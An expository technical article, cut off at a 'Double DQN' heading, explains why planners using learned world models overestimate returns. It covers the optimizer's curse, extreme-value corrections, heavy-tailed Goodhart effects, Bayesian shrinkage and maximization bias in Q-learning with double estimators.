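# Overestimation in planning with learned world models

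## What it means to plan inside a learned world model

A learned world model takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts the next situation, and often a reward. A planner uses the model to test plans before the agent acts. It proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, scores the predicted results and picks the sequence with the best score. Overestimation means that, on average over many decisions, the model predicts a higher return for the chosen plan than the agent obtains. This happens because predictions contain both upward and downward errors, and choosing the highest prediction tends to select one with an upward error.

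*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. The paper also notes that researchers have not agreed on what a world model should predict. Some models generate whole video frames, while others predict only a compact numerical code for the next state. A planner can use either kind, as long as the model's predictions depend on the action.

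### States, rewards and returns

In one example task, a robot arm must push a block across a table to a target 20 cm away. The state is everything that matters for what happens next, here the position and angle of the block and the position and speed of the gripper. A real arm must infer the state using only camera images and joint readings. An action is one small movement of the gripper. After each action the arm receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. In this example, the reward is how many centimetres closer to the target the block moved in that step, and it is negative if the block moved away. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

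The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect with a single reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so an agent does better by finishing sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. If a task never ends, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly how many steps ahead count. It is 20 steps for γ = 0.95, or two seconds for a robot arm that moves ten times a second, and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

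A value function gives the expected return from a state under some policy. A common variant, written Q, gives the expected return from a state and a first action. When the block is 5 cm short of the target and the gripper is right behind it, the value is a little under 5. If the gripper is between the block and the target instead, the value is lower, because the arm has to move around the block before getting any reward.

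### How a planner scores a plan

Simulating every candidate plan to the end of the task would take too long. Many planners therefore look a fixed number of steps ahead, H, and let a learned value function stand in for the rest. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, scored plans this way in a system called TD-MPC. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, kept the score for its successor, which they tested on 104 simulated control tasks with one set of settings. In simplified notation, a plan made of the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ gets the score

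$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \,\hat r(\hat s_h, a_h) \;+\; \gamma^H \,\hat V(\hat s_H), \qquad \hat s_{h+1} = \hat f(\hat s_h, a_h).$$

Hats mark learned functions. The dynamics $\hat f$ predict the next state, $\hat r$ predicts the reward, and $\hat V$ estimates the value of the last predicted state.

Suppose the planner scores a fast push, with H = 3 and γ = 0.95. The model predicts no progress while the gripper reaches the block, then 2 cm, then 3 cm, and the value function assigns 11 to the remaining 15 cm. The score is 0 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.9025 × 3 + 0.857 × 11, or about 14, and two thirds of it comes from the final value. Without that last term, if the arm were on the wrong side of the block, a plan that starts going around it would score no better than standing still, because the arm gets no reward during the three steps the detour takes.

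Each of the learned parts can err. The dynamics model may predict that the block slides on toward the target when the gripper would actually catch a corner and spin the block aside. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error in robot world models that generate video, where the gripper misses an object and the object rises with it anyway. They link this error to training data in which most grasps succeed. They also altered recorded arm movements and had their own model, before any corrective training, predict the resulting videos. Annotators found faulty interactions in 48 percent of 160 cases. Not every such fault makes the action look better than it is, but an object rising after a missed grasp does. Dynamics errors also affect the reward and the final value, since both are computed from predicted states.

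Even when the model predicts a state correctly, it can be wrong about that state's reward, or about its cost, which a planner tries to minimize. Many recent planners are given an image of the goal instead of a reward signal. A neural network turns the goal image and the predicted end of the plan into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the cost is the distance between them. The basic cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) averages squared differences over 256 patch embeddings of 1,280 numbers each. It weights a patch of bare table the same as a patch of block, so a plan can have a low cost just because most of the image matches.

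Goal-image planners often don't use a final value. When a planner does use one, a network trained on past experience estimates it at predicted states, which may be unlike anything in that experience. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) use the TD-MPC score and tested their system on a real robot arm aligning a wrench with a nut. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, they point out that uncertain final values can change how plans are ranked, and therefore what data the system collects next. In the block example, an error of 1 in the final value changes the score by 0.86, nearly as much as an error of 1 in the first reward.

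### How a planner finds a plan

The arm's movements are continuous, so no planner can score every possible plan. The simplest search method, random shooting, draws many action sequences at random, scores each one and keeps the best.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each batch to improve the next. It draws sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores them, keeps the best few (the elites), refits the distribution to those and draws again. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a planner on PushT, a simulated task much like the arm's, in which a round pusher must bring a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 10 and runs 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 plans for a single decision. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that in these planners the agent finally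 executes the average of the elites, a plan the planner has never scored.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) runs in similar rounds but weights the elites unequally. A plan's weight grows exponentially with its score, so the top plans influence the next round's distribution most, and an overrated plan has as much influence as a good one with the same score. TD-MPC2 uses MPPI. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) lists its default settings as a horizon of 3 steps, six rounds, 512 samples and 64 elites, with a learned policy proposing 24 of the candidate sequences. Programs for board games, where the moves are discrete, mostly use Monte Carlo tree search instead.

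The arm can carry out its whole plan, or it can use model predictive control, in which it executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Each new plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one, so a bad choice need not ruin the whole attempt. Zhang and Li measured the effect of replanning with a released world model called JEPA-WM. In PointMaze, where a ball must reach a marked region of a maze, the planner succeeded in 111 of 144 trials when it followed one plan throughout and in 131 when it replanned after every action. On PushT, with the same large search, replanning raised the success rate only from 67.4 to 68.1 percent.

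Scoring a fixed sequence of actions can mislead a planner even when the model is perfect. Murphy gives a two-step example with the actions "up" and "down". Going up first leads, with equal probability, to one of two states. In one state, a second "up" earns a reward of 30 and "down" earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Any fixed plan that starts with "up" is therefore worth 15 on average, while every plan that starts with "down" is worth 20, so the planner goes down. An agent that went up and observed the state before choosing its second action would earn 30 every time. The score of 15 underestimates what a replanning agent could achieve because a fixed plan commits to the second action before the state is known.

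### Overestimation, wrong ranking and regret

Suppose the arm has three plans to choose from. Each plan's true return is the reward the arm would collect if it carried out that plan and then followed its policy.

| Plan | Predicted return | True return | Prediction plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast push | 14 | 9 | 24 |
| Slow push | 12 | 11 | 22 |
| Detour | 5 | 6 | 15 |

The planner picks the fast push and overestimates its return by 14 − 9 = 5. The average error over the three plans is less than 2. How far the chosen plan's error tends to exceed the average depends on the number of plans and the spread of the errors. The model also ranks the fast push above the slow one, although the slow push actually returns more. Regret is what the arm loses by not using the best available plan, here 11 − 9 = 2. It is smaller than the overestimate because no plan on the list actually returns 14.

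Adding 10 to every prediction raises the overestimation from 5 to 15, but the same two plans remain in the wrong order, so the planner still picks the fast push, with a regret of 2. Subtracting 6 from the original predictions instead lowers the prediction for the fast push to 8, below its true return of 9. This removes the overestimation, but the planner still picks the fast push, with the same regret. A model whose only error was to add 10 to every true return would predict 19, 21 and 16. The planner would then choose the slow push, overestimate its return by 10 and have zero regret.

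A wrong ranking does not always cause regret either. If the model predicts 7 for the fast push, 12 for the slow push and 8 for the detour, it ranks the fast push and the detour in the wrong order, but the planner still chooses the slow push, which is the best plan.

Jia and colleagues put the point in general form for a planner that minimises a cost. They write the predicted cost of a plan as the cost of its real outcome plus an error,

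$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

and observe that an error shared by all candidates changes no choice. Only the part of the error that varies from plan to plan can do that. The shift does have to be equal across plans, which is easy to get wrong. A reward model that adds 1 to every step treats all three-step plans alike, but if some plans end early because the block has arrived, it favours the ones that dawdle. The level of the predictions also matters when the planner compares them with something outside the list. An operator who lets the arm move only for an expected return above 12 would approve the slow push at a predicted 21 and get 11.

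Such shifts occur in practice, and not only upward. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) ran eight versions of a robot policy both in a video model and on real two-armed robots, over 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but the model ranked the policies accurately. To measure ranking separately from level, the team found the largest real gap in success rate between each policy and any policy that the model ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these gaps over all policies. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature, that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but do help to rank policies. Both findings concern policies that people had chosen beforehand, whereas a planner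 searches for the highest score, which is a harder test of a ranking.

Zhang and Li ran that test by executing the candidates that planners had considered and computing the regret of the top-scored one. They divided it by the average regret of a random pick, so 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing no better than chance. In the table above, a random pick loses 2.33 on average and the fast push loses 2, a ratio of 0.86. For JEPA-WM's final candidates, after a small search, the ratio was 0.61 in PointMaze and 0.58 on PushT. Zhang and Li then replaced each predicted outcome with the real one and applied the same distance to the goal image. In PointMaze the ratio fell to 0.06, which suggests that errors in the predicted dynamics caused most of the regret. On PushT it fell only to 0.53, so this cost would have led to poor choices among those candidates even with exact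 predictions.

This kind of regret leaves out plans that were not among the candidates. To find out whether a planner missed a good plan or misjudged one, Jia and colleagues take a failed task with a known solution and score that solution with the planner's own cost. If the solution has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, they call the case a search failure, because the cost ranks the solution first but the search never produced it. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure, because the cost, which is computed on predictions, rates some failing candidate at least as well as a plan that works. They examined 20 failures on PushT with the DINO-WM world model, using 900 recorded candidates for each. In 17 of the 20, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates, so these were search failures.

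## Why the best of many noisy estimates is too high

In the block-pushing example, the planner expected 14 from the fast push and got 9. One such miss could be bad luck, but *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased upward. The paper is about business decisions such as investments, but its argument applies whenever a person or program picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates.

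Each option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimate $V_i$. In planning, the options are plans, $\mu_i$ is a plan's true return, and $V_i$ is its predicted return. The estimates are unbiased if each one equals its true value on average, $E[V_i \mid \mu] = \mu_i$. The option with the highest estimate is $i^*$.

### The proof

Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. The maximum is a convex function: averaging two lists and then taking the largest entry cannot give more than averaging the two largest entries. With the true values held fixed, it follows that

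$$E\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i E[V_i] \;=\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The last step holds because the chosen option cannot be better than the best one. The argument does not require the errors to be independent, Gaussian or equal in size.

Overestimation is the sum of the two gaps in the chain. The right gap is the average regret. The left gap is the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The left gap is zero only if the best option always has the highest estimate, alone or tied.

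In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, an analyst chooses between two equally good options, and overrates or underrates each by 1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high with probability 0.75, so the higher estimate exceeds the true value by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Choosing either option causes no regret, since both are equally good.

The overestimation shrinks when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and gave each estimate an error with standard deviation 1. The average overestimation is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2. At Δ = 1, it is still 0.54 even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The original paper printed 0.22 for Δ = 1 and 0.05 for Δ = 2, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a simulation error and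 corrected.

### How the excess grows with the number of options

Suppose N options are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The highest error is below some level only if all N errors are, so its distribution function is the Nth power of that of a single error. Averaging over that distribution gives an expected excess of mσ, where

$$m = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \varphi(x)\, dx.$$

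Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral and evaluates it numerically. Textbooks often replace m with √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm, but this value is too high at any realistic N. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, give the standard centring constant, which subtracts (log log N + log 4π)/(2√(2 log N)) from √(2 log N). Adding the mean of the limiting distribution, 0.577/√(2 log N), brings the result close to the exact value.

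| Options N | Exact m | √(2 log N) | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |

Having a hundred times as many options only doubles the excess. The excess is proportional to σ, so halving the size of the errors reduces it as much as cutting the list from 1,000 options to about 12.

### When some options are better than others

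Real plans differ in quality. Let the true values vary around zero with standard deviation τ, again Gaussian and independent of the errors. The estimates then have standard deviation √(τ²+σ²), so the winner's estimate averages m√(τ²+σ²). Among options with the same estimate, the average true value is the fraction τ²/(τ²+σ²) of that estimate. The winner's true value therefore averages

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \cdot m\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; \frac{m\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

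With τ = σ = 1, exactly half of the winner's estimate is real:

| Options N | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At N = 1,000, the planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan by 2.29. Of this, 0.95 is regret, and the other 1.34 is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value of the best available plan. Both parts grow with N, but so does the true value of the chosen plan, which more than doubles as N increases from 10 to 1,000. Searching fewer candidates to make the predictions more accurate would therefore lead to worse plans.

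### Errors that options share, and errors that differ in size

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, the plans for developing an oil field may all depend on a single estimate of how much oil is in the ground. An error in that estimate shifts the estimated value of every plan by a similar amount, so it doesn't change which plan looks best, and it averages out over many decisions. In the two-option case, perfectly correlated errors reduce the average overestimation from 0.5 to 0, and perfectly opposed errors raise it to 1, because one of the two estimates is then always too high.

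If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, only the unshared part of each error, with variance (1−ρ)σ², affects the choice, and the excess for equally good options falls to mσ√(1−ρ). In the example with 1,000 options and τ = σ = 1, a correlation of 0.75 lowers the winner's estimate from 4.58 to 3.62 and raises its true value from 2.29 to 2.90. The number of candidates can therefore be a poor guide to the excess when errors are correlated. The planner that Jia and colleagues studied scores 9,000 plans per decision, which would imply an excess of about 3.8σ if the plans were equally good and their errors independent. But many of those plans are close variants, which a learned model tends to misjudge similarly.

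Overestimation does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a planner compares 990 routine plans, whose estimates have errors with standard deviation 0.5, and 10 unusual plans, whose errors have standard deviation 3 because the model has little data on them. If all 1,000 plans are equally good, the highest routine estimate is too high by about 1.6 on average and the highest unusual one by about 4.6, so the planner chooses an unusual plan about 97 percent of the time. If the unusual plans are actually worse by 2, the planner still chooses one about 70 percent of the time, and loses 2 in true value each time it does. Adding the unusual plans to the list therefore lowers the true value of the chosen plan on average.

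*HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2025) analyses the same weakness when a learner estimates each option's value by averaging samples. If the learner reports the largest average as the value of the best option, the paper's bound on the mean squared error is proportional to log(2K)/n, where K is the number of options and n is the sample count of the least-sampled option. The paper also shows, with two equally good Gaussian options, that the error itself depends on the smallest count. A single rarely tried option can make the reported maximum arbitrarily inaccurate, however much data the learner has on the other.

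### Heavy-tailed errors

A Gaussian error above 5σ is about 4,700 times rarer than one above 3σ. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are much more common than under a Gaussian. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models an option's score as its true value V plus an error X, and analyzes how the average true value of options that score at least t changes as t rises. The analysis also applies to picking the best of N independent options because, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random option that scored higher.

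The estimate of an option with true value v exceeds a threshold t if its error exceeds t − v. If errors are standard Gaussian and the threshold is 5, an option worth 2 is 4,700 times as likely to exceed it as an option worth 0, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises. If instead the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, which is a power law, the ratio is 4.6 at a threshold of 5 and only 1.06 at a threshold of 100. Nearly every estimate above 100 is there because of a huge error, and an average option is almost as likely to have a huge error as a good one.

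Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each case, both of which require V and X to be independent:

- The winner's true value falls back to the average of all options if V has a finite mean, X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: when two errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. The tail condition is that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some p > 1.
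- The winner's true value grows without limit if V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero. Gaussian errors meet this condition.

In the first case, true value can rise for a while before it falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how the average true value of the selected options changes as selection tightens, for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average climbs and then levels off. With power-law errors, it climbs, drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average without any selection. From the power-law case they derive a rough rule that if scores and true values have a correlation of 0.99 over all options, selecting a smaller share than the top 14 percent may already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation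 of 0.99995. How the two tails compare matters more than the error's tail alone. When both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, a high score remains an excellent sign of a high true value.

These theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, but a model's errors may well depend on how good a plan is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls toward minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives another example, in which the options with the lowest true value have the largest errors, and the winner's true value falls below the average to the minimum.

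Dependence between true value and error can do harm even without heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly Gaussian with variances τ² and σ² and covariance c, the expected fraction of a very high score that is true value is (τ²+c)/(τ²+σ²+2c). They assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so a higher score means a worse option on average. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the errors average zero at every true value. True values are standard Gaussian, and scores are exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, which have Gaussian errors with variance 4. The top scores then come almost entirely from that middle band. They put the winner's limiting true value at 0, but weighting the band by the chance of exceeding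 a high score threshold gives 1, its upper edge. Either way, more search eventually stops producing better options.

Few measurements of such tails exist. Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. One reward model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly Gaussian, which suggests light-tailed errors, but its scores for random text were harder to classify. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found, however, that pushing a reward model's score too high made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this discrepancy arises because the error and the true value are not independent.

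### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision maker specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and specifies how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give a posterior distribution. The decision maker then ranks the options by their posterior means, $\hat v_i = E[\mu_i \mid V]$, where V now stands for the whole list of estimates.

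If the prior and the error model are correct, the expected surprise is zero, whatever the number of options. The estimates determine the choice $i^*$, and given those estimates, the expected true value of that option is $\hat v_{i^*}$ by definition. The expected surprise is therefore zero for every list of estimates, and so it is also zero when averaged over all of them. This works because the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, which the decision maker knows, while the raw estimates were unbiased given the unknown true values.

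In the Gaussian case, with a prior mean of $\mu_0$, the posterior mean is

$$\hat v_i = \mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - \mu_0).$$

With τ = σ = 1 and $\mu_0 = 0$, this turns the winning estimate of 4.58 into 2.29, its actual average worth. It also halves every other estimate, so the planner still picks the same plan. Shrinkage can change the choice when the estimates have errors of different sizes. *SAGE* (2026) uses this correction when repeatedly picking the best of several candidate prompts for a language model, and notes that a precisely measured candidate keeps almost all of its observed advantage, while a very noisy one loses almost all of it.

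A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two twenty-sided dice, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so whoever takes the box labeled 60 overestimates it by 15 and gets 5 fewer coins than the exact box holds. The noisy labels average 48.6 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The dice alone would give a standard deviation of 8.2, so they could account for nearly all of the spread. A prior fitted to these nine labels shrinks the estimate of 60 to about 49, which makes the exact box the best choice.

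Heavy-tailed errors require a different kind of shrinkage. If true values are Gaussian and errors follow a power law, the posterior mean rises with the score up to a point and then falls back toward the prior mean, because an enormous score is almost certainly an error. A decision maker with the correct model would pass over the highest score for a more believable one. On average, having more options never hurts such a decision maker. The Gaussian formula would only halve the same scores and still select the error.

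If the planner's prior is wrong, its expectation for the chosen plan is biased again. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 but the planner assumes 2. It multiplies the winning estimate by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so on average it expects 3.67 and gets 2.29. If it assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, it expects 0.92 and underestimates the plan by the same 1.38. These errors grow with m, which increases with the number of options. An error in the prior mean is less harmful when all estimates are equally noisy, because it shifts every posterior mean by the same amount.

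Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the decision maker should get these distributions. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing between charities, likewise criticises the use of Bayesian remedies when people understand the uncertainty poorly. The usual way to get a prior is empirical Bayes, which estimates it from the options themselves, as with the boxes. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably even more so after selection. They studied online experiments at Meta, which are used to choose the best-testing changes for launch, and gave each experiment its own shrinkage factor to limit the damage from a bad prior. In a later paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report less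 bias than existing methods in simulations and on Meta's data, even when the assumptions were substantially wrong.

A double estimator avoids the need for a prior by valuing the chosen option with a second, independent estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction can depend on whether the aim is to reduce regret or one of two forms of the winner's curse. For a planner, fitting the prior to ordinary candidates is risky because a long search is likely to end on an unusual plan, and errors on ordinary candidates are a poor guide to the size of errors on unusual ones.

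## Repeated overestimation in Q-learning and its remedies

When a planner adds a learned final value to each plan's score, errors in that value become errors in the score. Q-learning, one of the most common ways to learn values, takes a maximum over noisy estimates at every update, so the optimizer's curse inflates the values during training, before a planner uses them. Researchers call this form of the curse maximization bias. It can grow much larger than the overestimation in a single decision, because Q-learning uses each inflated value to update other values.

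### The maximum inside the target

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. After each step, which gives it a reward r and brings it to a new state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The step size α determines how far the estimate moves toward the target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the robot arm moves the block 2 cm for a reward of 2, and the highest estimate in the new state is 11, the target with γ = 0.95 is 2 + 0.95 × 11 = 12.45. The 11 is also an estimate, and updating one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. Because the 11 is the highest of several estimates, by Jensen's inequality it is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased.

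Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much this inflates the target. They assume that the n actions in s′ are equally good and that their estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε. All n errors are below x with probability $y^n$, where $y = (x+\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$. As x runs from −ε to ε, y runs from 0 to 1 with density $n y^{n-1}$, so the largest error averages

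$$\int_0^1 (2\varepsilon y - \varepsilon)\, n y^{n-1}\, dy \;=\; \varepsilon\Big(\frac{2n}{n+1} - 1\Big) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The target multiplies this by γ, so the inflation is γε(n−1)/(n+1). With ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.32 for two actions, 0.63 for five and 0.78 for ten. The inflation never exceeds γε, whereas the excess from Gaussian errors grows without limit as the number of options increases.

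The overestimation is smaller when actions differ in value. Thrun and Schwartz expect it to be near its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, and near zero in games with few good moves.

Errors can inflate the target even if they are not random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider n equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C > 0. The highest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$. With ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, reached when nine actions are overestimated by 1/3 and the tenth is underestimated by 3. They also fitted polynomials to the exact values at a few states. The curves were wrong between those states, and the highest of ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere.

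### How the bias accumulates

Suppose that each update adds a bias b to the target and that the values of the next states are already too high by B. The new target is then too high by b + γB. Starting from unbiased values, the bias after k rounds of updates is

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}) \;=\; b\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

which settles at b/(1−γ), or b times the effective horizon. A bias of 0.1 per update grows to 2 with γ = 0.95 and to 10 with γ = 0.99, where it takes 69 rounds to get halfway. This calculation assumes that the task never ends, that b is the same in every state, and that new errors of the same size appear in every round.

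Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give a version for errors that vary from state to state. If δ is the amount by which an estimate falls short of its own target, then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = E\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\Big].$$

The estimate therefore adds up errors along the whole future trajectory, weighting them the same way as rewards. The constant bias above is the case where δ = −b.

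In a task that ends, states farther from the end can accumulate more bias because their estimates depend on a longer chain of updates. Thrun and Schwartz study a task in which the only reward is 1 for entering a goal. Suppose each state has five equally good actions and ε = 0.1, so the largest of their errors averages c = 0.067. With γ = 0.99, the action that enters the goal has the correct value, 1. One step earlier, the estimate is 0.99 × 1.067 = 1.056 instead of 0.99, and two steps earlier it is 1.111 instead of 0.98. The estimates rise with distance from the goal, so the agent can prefer to move away from it. With this much overestimation at every step, the estimates rise this way whenever γ > 1/(1+c), here about 0.94.

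Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot with five actions that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With their best function approximator, the robot failed completely to learn the task at a discount factor of 0.98. With one of the neural networks they tried, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

### A worthless branch with many noisy actions

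In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) isolate the effect in a task with two decisions. The agent starts in state A. If it goes right, the episode ends with a reward of 0. If it goes left, it gets 0 and reaches state B, which offers many actions. Each ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1 on average, so the agent should always go right.

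Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them four times. An average of four rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest of ten standard Gaussian errors averages 1.54, so the highest estimate in B averages about −0.1 + 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.67. Q-learning passes this number back to A as the value of going left. After 100 tries of each action, the highest estimate still averages 0.05, and this average falls below zero only after nearly 240 tries of each. If B had only one action, its estimate would average −0.1 from the start.

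Sutton and Barto averaged 10,000 simulated runs in which the agent took a random action 10 percent of the time, so it went left at least 5 percent of the time. At first it went left much more often than right. Even in the long run, it went left about 5 percent more often than was optimal, partly because their constant step size of 0.1 kept the estimates noisy. The agent could correct its overestimates only by going left. Going left took it to B, where it tended to retry whichever action it overrated, and the poor rewards then lowered that estimate, so the bias shrank with experience.

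### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Q-learning uses the same estimates both to choose the best next action and to value it. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the two with a double estimator. It splits the data at random into two sets, A and B, and estimates every option's value from each set. The A estimates determine the choice, $a^* = \arg\max_a \mu^A_a$, and the reported value is the B estimate of that option. Errors in B had no influence on the choice, so they average out:

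$$E[\mu^B_{a^*}] \;=\; E[\mu_{a^*}] \;\le\; \max_a \mu_a.$$

On average, the reported value equals the true value of the chosen option, which is lower than the value of the best option by the average regret. The Q-learning target is meant to contain the best action's value, so this shortfall counts as underestimation.

Splitting the data also makes each estimate noisier. Suppose the estimates from each half have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, so that estimates from all the data have errors with standard deviation 0.71. If two options are both worth 1, the higher of the two full-data estimates averages 1.40, while the double estimator averages exactly 1. If the options are worth 1 and 0, the averages are 1.08 and 0.76, so the double estimator is further from the correct answer of 1.

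Double Q-learning applies this to the target. The agent keeps two tables of values, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and can use their average to decide how to act. After each step, it flips a coin to decide which table to update. To update $Q_A$, the agent finds the action $a^*$ with the highest $Q_A$ value in the new state and moves $Q_A(s,a)$ toward $r + \gamma\, Q_B(s',a^*)$. To update $Q_B$, it swaps the roles of the tables. This doubles the memory but not the computation per step. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

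One of van Hasselt's experiments used roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and the player can bet again after each one. With γ = 0.95 and 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. By then the estimates were within 4 cents of each other, so taking their maximum added hardly any new bias, and nearly all of the error was left over from earlier rounds. When the step size is 1/k at the kth update, as it was here, a bias shared by all bets shrinks only in proportion to $k^{-(1-\gamma)} = k^{-0.05}$, so halving it takes about a million times as many updates. With a step size of $1/k^{0.8}$, Q-learning still valued the bets at about $9.60. The bias was almost the same for all bets but did not affect walking away, which is worth exactly $0, so a player who trusted these values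 would never leave. Double Q-learning converged much faster, without significant underestimation.

In a small grid maze with random rewards, the Double Q-learning agent received much more reward per step than the Q-learning agent. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the true value than Q-learning's.

### Double DQN

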